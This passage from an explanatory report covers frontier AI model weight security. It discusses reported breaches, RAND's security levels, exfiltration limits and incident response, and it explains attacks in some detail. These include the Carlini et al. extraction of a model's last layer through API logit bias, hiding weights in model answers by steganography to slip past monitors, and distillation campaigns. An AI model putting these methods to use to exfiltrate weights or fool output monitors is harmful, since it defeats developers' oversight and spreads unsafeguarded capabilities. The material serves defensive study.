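The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and copied details from a forum where employees discussed new technology. According to the newspaper, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models. OpenAI told its staff about the break-in in April 2023 but did not tell the public.

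The clearest case of 2026 came through a supplier. In April, a small group on the chat service Discord began using Claude Mythos Preview, a cybersecurity model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), which relied on Bloomberg's reporting, the group guessed the model's location from knowledge of Anthropic's past practices. Other hackers had earlier taken that information from Mercor, an AI training company.

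The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a group of unauthorized users gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced its programme for it. The group had reportedly used the model ever since, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

This was unauthorised use of a model on someone else's servers, and Anthropic could end it by closing off access. If the group had taken the weights, closing off access would not have stopped them. Still, the case shows how small leaks combine, in this case a contractor's login and an old description of Anthropic's habits, neither of which looks like a serious loss by itself.

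### What silence can and can't show

No frontier laboratory has publicly confirmed that a hacker or insider stole the weights of one of its closed models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light by early December 2026. The report evidently does not count the LLaMA and Mistral leaks as theft.

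A company might not notice a theft, or might keep it quiet, as OpenAI did for a time with a lesser intrusion. RAND says most advanced, persistent intruders go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said the public never hears about the vast majority of top-level state attacks.

The absence of reported thefts is weaker evidence against theft by states than against theft by criminals. A criminal gang would probably demand a ransom, sell copies or show off, while a state would try to use the model quietly. Suppose that, before checking the news, someone put the chance that each had stolen a leading model at 20%, and assumed that a criminal theft would stay secret 20% of the time and a state theft 90% of the time. If no theft had been reported, the estimate should fall to about 5% for criminals but only to about 18% for states. These numbers are invented,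 but similar assumptions give the same pattern.

Theft by a state is at least plausible. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale. RAND designed that level to stop criminal groups and insiders, but not leading state-backed hackers. The Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. Even if the report is accurate, it doesn't show that anyone has stolen the companies' models.

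### How much a theft would matter

The developer's investment is the most obvious loss. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using GPT-4 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so $78 million would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

After a theft, the developer still has its model and its customers, so how much money it loses depends on what the thief does. A foreign company that could sell access to the model cheaply at home, out of reach of American courts, would do more commercial damage than a criminal who had to keep the model secret.

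The damage that theft would do to a country's lead in AI is harder to estimate. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that adversaries with stolen weights "could erase potentially years of technological advantage" and make an AI race worse. "Years" looks too high for 2026, because rivals already have strong models. In a joint report on Chinese AI, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists "near-frontier performance" among the reasons American companies use Chinese open-weight models. It also finds that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, a rival can already get part of the benefit of theft without stealing the weights.

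The public has more reason to worry about a stolen copy without safeguards or monitoring. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, then banned and reported the accounts. Anthropic could do this because they were using its servers, but it would have no account to ban if a thief ran a private copy.

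The harm from a theft depends on how much more capable the stolen model is than those the thief could already download, because anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model too. In September 2026 the evaluation company Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5, the leading closed model, a score of 58 on its index of general ability, with the model at its strongest setting. Xiaomi reported scores on the same index of 46.3 for its own open-weight model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and 44 for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

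The gap between models can be smaller on particular tasks than it is overall. Moonshot concedes that Kimi K3 trails the top American models overall, but claims it did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Moonshot is describing its own product, but its claim suggests that a thief who wants general programming help may gain little from stealing a top model. Theft could be much more useful to someone who wants the best model for hacking or biology.

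Index points don't translate directly into months, but a stolen model arguably loses its advantage quickly. If open models catch up with the stolen one after eight months and the thief needs two months to get it working, the advantage lasts six months. That may hardly justify the risk for a company selling subscriptions.

Ageing matters less in two situations. A model that can find serious software flaws can do a lot of damage in six months, before defenders have fixed them. A state that stays inside the developer's network can also take each new version as it appears, so its copy never gets old. It could even take unreleased models. The sceptic's argument therefore applies best to a single theft for profit and is weak for long-term espionage.

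The need for scarce hardware is a weaker objection. To run a one-terabyte model, a thief needs a terabyte of chip memory plus some working space. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes, which is just enough. Such a server costs a few hundred thousand dollars, within the budget of a major criminal group in RAND's scheme. Developers rarely publish the size of their leading models, which may be several times larger, but a thief can compress them.

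One server might be enough to run a stolen model for a team of hackers, but not for millions of people. A country that wanted to use the model throughout its economy would need many more chips, which export controls or shortages could keep it from getting. A lack of chips also gives a country a stronger reason to steal, because training a comparable model would tie up thousands of them for months.

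## Securing model weights and responding to a theft

A developer protects its weights mainly by limiting who and what can access them, and how much data can leave the machines that hold them. The necessary limits depend on the attacker, so RAND based its five security levels on its five classes of attacker.

### RAND's five security levels

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The right-hand column shows how RAND's measures would affect a researcher who wants to work with a model.

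| Level | Attackers it should stop | How a researcher works with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Signs in with a password and a code from a phone, then opens the file. The system logs the access. |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Also needs a hardware security key. The weights stay on servers and never go onto a laptop. |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Can't copy the file freely. Sends requests through a reviewed program, works under a limit on output, or uses a sealed-off computer. |
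| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Goes through special hardware that accepts only a few kinds of request. The cables limit how much data can leave. |
| SL5 | Plausibly, most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Goes to a guarded site with an authorised colleague and works on a network with no outside connection. |

The biggest change for staff comes at SL3, because below that level an employee with permission to use the weights can usually also copy them. RAND counts insiders among the biggest risks to an SL2 system. At SL4, the developer builds the most important limits into hardware instead of trusting software to enforce them. RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

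The higher levels also need more independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer is independent only if it would still hold after all the others had failed. If each layer had a 20% chance of failing, two would fail together 4% of the time, and eight about once in 390,000 attempts. But if one administrator's account can switch off all eight, they count as a single layer.

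The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an operation that a state had made a top priority.

Model weights are only as secure as their least protected copy. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own machines and laptops. A developer that allows this falls short of SL2, however secure its data centre is.

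### What the laboratories disclose

RAND describes its security levels as a rough guide, not a complete standard, so no auditor can certify a laboratory at SL3. Laboratories can only describe their measures or name a level they are aiming for.

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. It said they included two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on outgoing bandwidth, and that they weren't meant to stop states that specifically targeted the company. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's 2026 policy, Anthropic is keeping these protections and extending them to insider threats. Its recommendations for the industry also include SL4, a higher bar than the one it set itself in 2025.

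OpenAI and Google DeepMind also tie security measures to how capable a model is. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's security levels, but the levels it recommends are targets and don't show which measures are in place.

There is little sign of outside checks on weight security. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on external review of the company's risk reports, and the first of these reports lists notable security controls. Reading a report is a much weaker test than trying to steal the weights. At SL3, RAND recommends that an elite outside team attempt the theft with access to the developer's code and an employee's credentials.

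No frontier laboratory appears to have published the result of such a test. The December 2026 newspaper report that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 relied on two unnamed people. Publishing the details of a test would help attackers, but a laboratory could still name the testers and say whether they got the weights out.

### People, approvals and suppliers

Giving fewer people access to the weights leaves an attacker fewer targets. If each account had a 0.5% chance of being compromised in a year, a company with 500 such accounts would have a 92% chance of having at least one compromised. With 50 accounts, the chance would be 22%. At SL3, RAND would let 100 people run their own code on the weights under an output limit, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Some of its experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people, but others thought that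 unnecessary or impractical.

Developers also need to restrict programs' access to the weights. If a function returns one weight per call, a thief can copy a trillion-weight model by calling it a trillion times. An interface that takes in text and returns only text is much harder to abuse.

Two-person approval stops a single rogue employee, or a hacker with one employee's account, from copying the weights or weakening the code that guards them. It fails if the attacker controls two accounts, if the second person approves requests without reading them, or if engineers can skip the check. At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code guarding the weights takes effect, so that an attacker with two accounts can't alter it overnight.

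Because spies are rare, most employees flagged by staff vetting will probably be honest. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, one of whom is a spy, and its screening flags 90% of spies and 5% of honest people. The screening will flag about 50 honest employees, so a flagged person has less than a 2% chance of being the spy. Vetting also misses people who are recruited later, some of whom may not know whom they are helping. RAND notes that a foreign agent can pose as someone who wants more openness, or slower AI progress, to win over an employee who already believes in that cause.

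Colleagues may notice warning signs that screening misses. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

Supplier checks reduce the risk of an attack through a third-party product. At SL4, only approved applications may run on machines with access to the weights. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict review, because they depend on so many other packages. It also asks for evidence of how suppliers build their software. This evidence can reveal tampering during the build, but not malicious code written by the supplier.

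### Encryption while the model runs

Confidential computing makes decrypted weights readable only inside a protected area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, that even the server's administrator can't see into. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw this as the next step for weight security.

Before sending the decryption key, the developer needs to know that it is dealing with a genuine chip running the right program. The check is called attestation, and a typical version works like this:

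1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of the software it has loaded. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character.
3. The developer's key server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and the hash with its secret key. Because the number is new each time, an attacker can't reuse an old reply.
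4. The key server checks the signature and looks for the hash on its list of approved programs. If both are in order, it sends the decryption key in a form that only that chip can open.

Model weights can be kept encrypted except inside a protected area of the server, where only an approved program can read them. This protects the weights from a thief who copies the disk, and it should also protect them from a cloud administrator who reads the server's memory. It doesn't help if the approved program has a flaw, or if someone hides weights in the model's answers, which have to leave the protected area.

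Current AI chips also have security gaps. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so an attacker who breaks the main processor's protection may get past the AI chip's too. Manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. An attacker may also be able to extract data by combining several operations that are each authorised.

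### Isolated networks and the draft for SL5

Thiergart and her co-authors wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. The group wants frontier laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1, from March 2026, concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings and new chip features. Its acknowledgements include the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, with a note that this doesn't imply endorsement.

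Under the draft, all work on the most sensitive models happens on a network with no outside connections. Anything that needs to read the weights runs in a "weight enclave" on that network, where only tested and signed code can run. Other research stays on the isolated network but outside the enclave. Each enclave must fit in one facility, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. Larger transfers must go on encrypted drives.

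Isolation stops a hacker on the internet from reaching the weights directly, but it does not stop an insider or malicious data that staff bring in. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding incoming data in a separate area for screening, but concede that even the best available screening is inadequate against sophisticated attackers. They also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough for SL5 without government help.

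A model on this network can't serve the public. The draft is mainly for laboratories whose best models are close to doing AI research on their own, at which point using a model internally may be worth more than selling subscriptions to it. For models that do serve the public, RAND suggests keeping the weights in sealed devices that can answer questions or allow limited further training but can't output the weights. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device.

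In Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, the lead author of RAND's study proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

### How fast two terabytes can leave

A model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief needs about 4.4 hours to copy it at 1 gigabit a second, or about 185 days at 1 megabit a second.

A thief may not need the whole file. RAND advises developers to assume that a model can still be good with only four bits kept per parameter, and that part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. To be safe, it suggests treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are. The last column of the table uses RAND's example limit for SL4, which allows data equal to at most 5% of the weights' size to leave in a year. For this model, that is about 25 kilobits a second.

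| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabit a second | At 5% of the file a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days | 20 years |
| Four-bit copy | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days | 5 years |
| One-tenth of the file | 200 gigabytes | 27 minutes | 19 days | 2 years |

A limit built into a cable or simple hardware still works after a hacker has taken over every server behind it, but it has to cover the total from all users. For SL3, RAND suggests that researchers could each take out 1 gigabyte a month, with at most 50 accounts. A thief would need almost 42 years to extract the four-bit copy with one account, but ten months with all 50. The 50 quotas add up to 600 gigabytes a year, which for this model is 30 times the 1% annual total that RAND gives as an example for the same kind of access.

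These limits do little to protect a developer's methods. RAND points out that some algorithmic insights can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

These limits are also far too low for a public service. If 10,000 people are reading answers at any moment, each at 50 tokens a second and four bytes a token, the service sends out 2 megabytes a second. At that rate, it sends out as much data as the full weights every 12 days and as much as the four-bit copy every three. A limit of 25 kilobits a second could serve only about 16 people at once.

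Limiting the rate of each account doesn't solve the problem. RAND says a limit of 100 tokens a second per account would probably make a theft take months, but the time depends on how many accounts the thief has. One account at that rate would need more than 150 years to receive 2 terabytes, while 10,000 accounts would need less than six days.

### Checking answers for hidden data

An intruder who controls the server that generates a model's answers could hide the model's weights in them, a technique called steganography. For example, the intruder could make the model write "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1, and a reader would see nothing wrong. Ordinary monitoring may not catch this, and FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring techniques that work in company networks may not be feasible at the data rates of AI systems.

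*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking a model's answers with a second, trusted server. The software derives each random-looking word choice from a starting number called a seed. With the same weights and seed, the trusted server can work out which word the model should have chosen. If the seed led to "big" and the answer contains "large", something may be wrong.

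Even an honest server produces some mismatches, because chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run. The method therefore estimates how likely each token is to have come from an honest run. Checking an answer is typically three to ten times faster than generating it, because a server can process the finished answer all at once.

On an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, the method cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5%, slowing theft by a factor of more than 200. In the paper's example, a service sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, and with the method, stealing its 1-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of one. By the same arithmetic, stealing a four-bit copy of the 2-terabyte model would take 100 days instead of half a day.

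The real benefit is probably smaller. The one-day figure assumes that every outgoing byte carries stolen data, which would turn the answers into gibberish. A thief who keeps the text readable already steals data much more slowly, so the method slows him by a smaller factor. The false-alarm rate is also unclear, because the paper gives it as both 1% and 0.01%, which would mean either 10,000 or 100 false alarms in a million honest checks.

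The defence fails if the intruder also controls the trusted server. It covers only the answers, so the intruder could still send the file out by another route. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses the same problem. A test is "anytime-valid" if a monitor can check the result after every answer without raising the overall risk of a false alarm.

Rinberg and colleagues argue that any detection scheme forces a thief to choose between stealing the weights quickly, which risks discovery, and stealing them so slowly that the model may be out of date before he has all of it.

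### The cost to research

Restricting access to weights slows down the people who study them. Suppose a researcher wants to save a model's internal state for later analysis. If the model has 100 layers that each produce 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, the researcher must save 2 megabytes for every token. Under one of RAND's example limits for SL3, 400 kilobytes an hour, exporting one token's data would take five hours. The researcher would have to run the analysis on the secure system that holds the weights and export only the results.

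Many teams would also have to rewrite their tools. RAND says that much popular software for debugging models and studying how they work gives full access to the weights, so it doesn't meet SL3. SL5 requires large transfers to go by physical drive, which might rule out training one model across several sites. A courier who delivers a 2-terabyte drive in 12 hours moves data at a fairly high average rate, 370 megabits a second, but the other site can't use any of the data until the drive arrives.

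A developer that accepts these costs alone may fall behind its rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic once promised to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place, but now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them. GovAI gives one of RAND's security levels as an example. The argument is reasonable for SL4 and SL5, which are expensive and slow to reach. It is weaker for basic measures, such as keeping weights off laptops, which cost little and are in a company's own interest.

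A developer can reduce the burden of security by applying the strictest rules only to its most capable models. The SL5 draft does this and lets researchers use lower-risk models outside the enclaves. Some of the security work has other benefits, since a server that checks answers for hidden data will also find ordinary bugs.

### NIST's overlays and data-centre standards

Most of these defences appear in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue of controls, but only in general terms. Control SC-7(10), for example, requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration and to test for it at a frequency the organisation chooses. The SL5 Task Force's overlay adapts this control to AI laboratories by calling for a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the enclave, low enough that stealing the weights would take too long to be worthwhile.

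NIST is writing its own overlays for AI in a project called COSAiS. Its August 2025 concept paper proposed five, covering generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The overlay for developers matters most for protecting weights, because most organisations that would use the other four never hold a frontier model's weights. NIST was still developing the overlays in January 2026, according to Megas and colleagues.

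An overlay has a practical advantage over a new standard because a company that already follows SP 800-53 for a government contract can see what it has to add. But NIST's overlays are for all kinds of AI users, so they are unlikely to require anything close to SL5.

Work on standards for the buildings and machines is also under way. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* found no security standard specifically for AI data centres. The European standards body ETSI now has a specification for the platforms that host AI models, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, published in July 2026, looks for gaps in current practice and makes basic recommendations.

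The agenda NIST (2026) posted that month for a workshop on the subject includes a talk called "RAND SL3 Standard". If RAND turns SL3 into a proper standard, an auditor could then check a laboratory's claim to meet it.

### The first days after a suspected theft

Suppose an alert shows that a server with access to the 2-terabyte model has sent 300 gigabytes to an unknown address over 12 days. RAND left theft response out of its 2024 study, and there doesn't seem to be a published standard plan for stolen weights, so the developer has to adapt ordinary incident response.

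The response team should first cut the connection. Investigators sometimes let an intruder continue so they can learn his methods, but this one is taking about a gigabyte an hour, which the developer can never get back. If he wants a four-bit copy, he will have it in eight more days. The team may also have to stop a training run, and FAI notes that the lost computing time complicates such decisions. Pausing 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost nearly $1 million a day, so the company should decide in advance who can order a pause.

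The team then has to find out what data was taken. The 300 gigabytes could be harmless logs, 15% of the full weights file or 60% of a copy compressed to four bits per weight. Storage records show whether anyone read the weights, and a compression program on the server would suggest the intruder made a smaller copy. If the intruder encrypted the data, the team may never be certain what was taken and should plan for the worst case that fits the records.

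Before rebuilding the server, the team should copy its memory as well as its disks. The memory may still contain the key the intruder used to encrypt the data, which the team could use to decrypt any traffic it has recorded. Some of the evidence may belong to a cloud company. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) warns that an AI vendor's contract may say nothing about helping with an investigation, and recommends adding a duty to cooperate before an incident. It also recommends including people with machine-learning expertise in the investigation.

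Next, the team replaces passwords, access tokens and encryption keys. This protects the copies of the weights the developer still has, but not any that the thief took unencrypted. If the thief took an encrypted file without its key, the team has to protect the old key, because it will still open the stolen file even after the developer re-encrypts its own copies. Once the team no longer needs the old key for the investigation, it should destroy every copy of it.

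The team also has to work out whether the thief can run the stolen copy. This requires enough of the weights, suitable hardware and the model's architecture, though RAND says the thief might infer the architecture from the weights. If the records show which parts the thief took, engineers can assemble the same 300 gigabytes on an isolated machine and test them. Many models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parts for each token, and RAND warns that even a quarter of such a model might be dangerous.

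If the thief may have a working copy of the model, the developer should test what it can do with its safeguards removed, since the thief can remove them. The test has to use the stolen version, because the public model's test results are a poor guide to an early checkpoint, which may never have had safety training. To judge how much danger the theft adds, the developer should compare the results with those of open-weight models.

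The developer should tell the government before it fully understands the theft. RAND's security levels include reporting severe breaches to law enforcement from SL2 upwards. Agencies may recognise the attacker from other cases, and if the model is good at finding software flaws, they can help warn the companies whose software is at risk. The developer shouldn't wait for a law to require this. Legal 500 points out that breach notification laws usually cover personal information, and a file of weights may not qualify.

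### Looking for the copy

A developer may be able to recognise its model in someone else's product by a fingerprint, a feature that identifies the model from its answers. One way to make a fingerprint is to train the model to give particular answers to a few secret, meaningless questions. If an unrelated model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving each answer, its chance of getting three out of ten right is about one in 8 million. A thief can train the model further to erase the fingerprint, but won't know which questions to test.

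Watermarks are less useful here. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text a model generates, and many systems create it by adjusting the software's word choices during generation. A thief who runs the weights with his own software can leave that step out. A watermark trained into the weights would be copied with them, although further training might weaken it.

Either method works only if the developer can query the suspected copy or read its output. A company selling a stolen model would have to give customers access to it, but an intelligence service could use one privately for years. A match may not prove theft, because a rival's model trained on the original's answers might show some of the same patterns. Comparing the two sets of weights directly would provide much stronger evidence, but the developer would need to obtain the suspected copy's weights.

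### Planning for a file nobody can recall

A developer can correct a fault in its own model for every customer at once, but it can't correct a stolen copy or add safeguards to it. Most of the useful work therefore has to happen before a theft.

Security has to be ready before training starts, because the first good checkpoint is already worth stealing. SL5 requires secure buildings and chips that take years to produce, while training takes months. A laboratory that wants SL5 for a model in 2029 has to start work now, before it knows how capable the model will be.

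The developer can also reduce what a thief would gain. It can delete checkpoints that nobody needs. If a new model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can let the makers of important software use it first, so that a thief who gets the model later finds fewer flaws left to exploit.

The limit on outgoing data should depend on how long an intruder might go unnoticed. Suppose a developer thinks it could take 200 days to discover an intruder, treats 200 gigabytes as the useful size of its model, and wants to lose no more than a tenth of that. It can let out 20 gigabytes in 200 days, or about 9 kilobits a second. A research network that mostly sends out short results can work within that limit. A popular chatbot needs more than a thousand times as much, so a developer that can't accept the theft of a particular model may have to keep it off public servers.

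## Copying a model through its outputs

A competitor can copy part of a model by collecting its answers, even if the developer keeps the weights secure. In model extraction, an attacker uses the model's answers to queries to work out some of its weights or its internal structure. In distillation, someone trains another model on the answers to copy the original's abilities. The new model has its own weights and may have a different design. Nobody appears to have publicly extracted more than a very small part of a large commercial model, and the accusations that American companies and agencies made in 2026 are about distillation.

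### Recovering one layer

A language model gives each word in its vocabulary (strictly, each token) a score, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next word. Its last layer calculates the scores by multiplying a fixed matrix, W, by the hidden vector, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. The hidden vector is much shorter than the list of scores. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, the hidden vector has 4,096 numbers and the list of scores has 32,000.

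Every list of scores comes from the same matrix, so the lists can't vary freely. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this fact to recover the last layer of commercial models. A toy model can illustrate the method. It has four words, a hidden vector of two numbers, and a matrix W with rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1).

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Scores of the four words (visible) |
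|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| C | (2, −1) | 2, −1, 1, 5 |

An attacker who sees only the right-hand column can notice that C's scores are B's minus A's. The scores for any further prompt would also be some mixture of A's and B's. Only two of the lists are independent, so the attacker learns that the hidden vector has two numbers.

The score lists for A and B, placed side by side, also give the attacker W multiplied by a two-by-two matrix made from the secret hidden vectors. The attacker can't undo that multiplication, because a model with this altered W and suitably altered hidden vectors would produce exactly the same scores. The attacker has therefore recovered the layer "up to a linear change", and Carlini and colleagues prove that nobody can fully remove this ambiguity for models of the usual design.

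On a real model, rounding errors prevent any list from being an exact mixture of the others, so the researchers look for the point where new lists add nothing larger than those errors. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model whose hidden vector has 2,048 numbers, they needed slightly more than 2,048 prompts, and their estimate of the vector's length was off by one.

Commercial services did not return full lists of scores. OpenAI's API, the interface through which other software queries its models, gave probabilities for only the five most likely words. But it also let customers raise the scores of chosen words to steer the output. By raising the scores of a few words at a time and correcting for the increase, the researchers could work out all the scores.

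The attack was cheap. Finding the size of the hidden vector cost $1 for OpenAI's ada model and $2 for babbage, and recovering the whole last layer cost $4 and $12. Finding the size for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. The researchers estimated that recovering those models' last layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but they did not do so, to keep the weights secure. OpenAI had approved the work and confirmed that the sizes were right.

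The method copied only the last layer, which in LLaMA 65B, an open model the researchers tested it on, holds about 262 million numbers, or 0.4% of the total. They saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it. The size of the hidden vector would still give a rival some idea of the model's overall size, which developers often keep secret, because the two tend to grow together.

After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper suggests, among other things, preventing customers from both seeing probabilities and raising scores in the same query, which would make the attack cost about ten times as much. Removing the score-raising feature would stop the attack, but some honest customers use it to limit a model to a fixed set of answers.

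### Training on a teacher's answers

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The large model is the teacher and the small one is the student. A developer that owns the teacher can see its probability for every possible next word and can train the student to match them. At each position in the text, training reduces the loss

*L* = −Σ *p*(*v*) ln *q*(*v*)

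where *p*(*v*) is the teacher's probability for word *v*, *q*(*v*) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

A competitor usually sees only the text. The loss at each position is then

*L* = −ln *q*(*w*)

where *w* is the word the teacher actually wrote. Developers use the same formula to train a model on text from the web.

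Suppose the teacher gives "large" a probability of 60%, "big" 30% and "huge" 10%, while the student gives them 50%, 25% and 25%. If the teacher's probabilities are available, the loss is 0.97, against a minimum of 0.90, and training moves all three of the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If only the text is available, the student learns from this position that the teacher wrote "large", but not that "big" was a reasonable second choice.

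The two losses are the same when averaged over many samples, but collecting the samples takes time. A competitor would need about 900 samples of the same passage to estimate the 30% probability of "big" to within three percentage points. In practice, a student model also learns from similar passages, so it needs fewer samples of each one. Hiding the probabilities makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

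A competitor can also use the teacher model to grade the student's answers. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had Claude models grade answers against a list of criteria. Those grades can serve as the scores in reinforcement learning. A student trained this way isn't limited to imitating the teacher, because it can earn a high grade for an answer the teacher would never have written.

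The student model must already be quite capable before distillation. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, describes a 2024 experiment at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba had already trained at much greater expense. Reuters concludes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

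A student is also unlikely to pick up the teacher's safeguards. If the competitor never asks the teacher a dangerous question, the training data contains no refusals. The student may still learn dangerous skills, because a model trained on thousands of ordinary programming answers learns much of what an attacker needs.

### What reasoning traces add

A student model can learn almost nothing from a teacher model that answers a hard mathematics problem with just "42". A 2,000-word reasoning trace might show which approach the teacher tried first, where it found a mistake and how it checked the result. This is why developers show summaries instead of the full traces.

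OpenAI has measured how much it gains by hiding its models' reasoning. In a study that forms part of its *Combatting adversarial distillation* of 20 November 2026, researchers trained two versions of the same pretrained student model on a teacher model's work on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. One version learned from the teacher's exact reasoning. The other learned from the final answers, summaries and tool use that a customer normally sees.

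After this first stage, the student with the exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests. That advantage shrank when OpenAI trained both students further with reinforcement learning. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the student with the traces stayed ahead only when it could use the most computing power tested, and the other student did better with less. OpenAI still concludes that hiding traces can limit the transfer of hacking skills. That seems fair for the most demanding tasks, but the study also suggests that a competitor with the money for reinforcement learning often doesn't need the traces. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to hide its models' reasoning, and nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the study.

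### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on China a memo about DeepSeek. OpenAI accused the company of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI" and other American laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026). *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, in The News, quotes a passage in which OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third parties that hid the source. Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model, according to the legal and security site Lawfare.

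On 23 February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

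The White House took up the complaint in a 23 April memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser. He accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). He also argued that the resulting models only appear to match American ones, at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

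SCSP, a Washington think tank, reports in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that in June Anthropic attributed a still larger campaign to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes a smaller campaign in July, in which people tried to recover OpenAI's hidden reasoning. OpenAI said people associated with Moonshot were at the core of that campaign, but it wasn't sure that all the operators were working together.

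| Accused | What the provider counted | Accounts | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Part of about 24,000 | Anthropic |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Part of about 24,000 | Anthropic |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Part of about 24,000 | Anthropic |
| Alibaba-affiliated operators | Over 28.8 million exchanges, 22 April to 5 June | Almost 25,000 | Anthropic |
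| People associated with Moonshot, and perhaps others | 16,000 attempts to extract reasoning, 24 and 25 July | Over 4,000 | OpenAI |
| Moonshot AI | Almost 300,000 relayed customer requests in ten days | 5,380 | Anthropic |

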